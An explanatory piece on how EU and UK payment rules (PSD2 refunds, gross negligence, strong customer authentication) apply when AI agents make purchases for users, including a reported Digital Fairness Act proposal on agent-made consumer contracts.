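The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires the payer's bank to refund an unauthorised payment. The payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if someone stole or misused their card, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The directive doesn't specify whether a general instruction to an AI agent counts as consent to every payment it makes, or whether giving the agent card details could be gross negligence.

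Strong customer authentication also complicates payments by agents. It requires at least two independent proofs of the payer's identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the payer must know the amount and the recipient. *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, a Solicitors Journal article for UK lawyers, says that many of these checks assume a person is present. An agent might use a token created after the user authenticated, or pay a merchant the user had already listed as trusted, but whether either arrangement is sufficient depends on how it records the user's consent. The article also says that no specific guidance covers liability when an AI agent is involved.

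A kettle purchase therefore fits the existing rules better if the user approves it on a screen showing £54 and the shop's name than if the agent makes it alone. But the approval protects the user less if the shop is fake, because the bank can cite it as evidence of consent.

Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for handling payment disputes, reports that an EU proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, covers consumer contracts made by AI agents. The proposal would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it.
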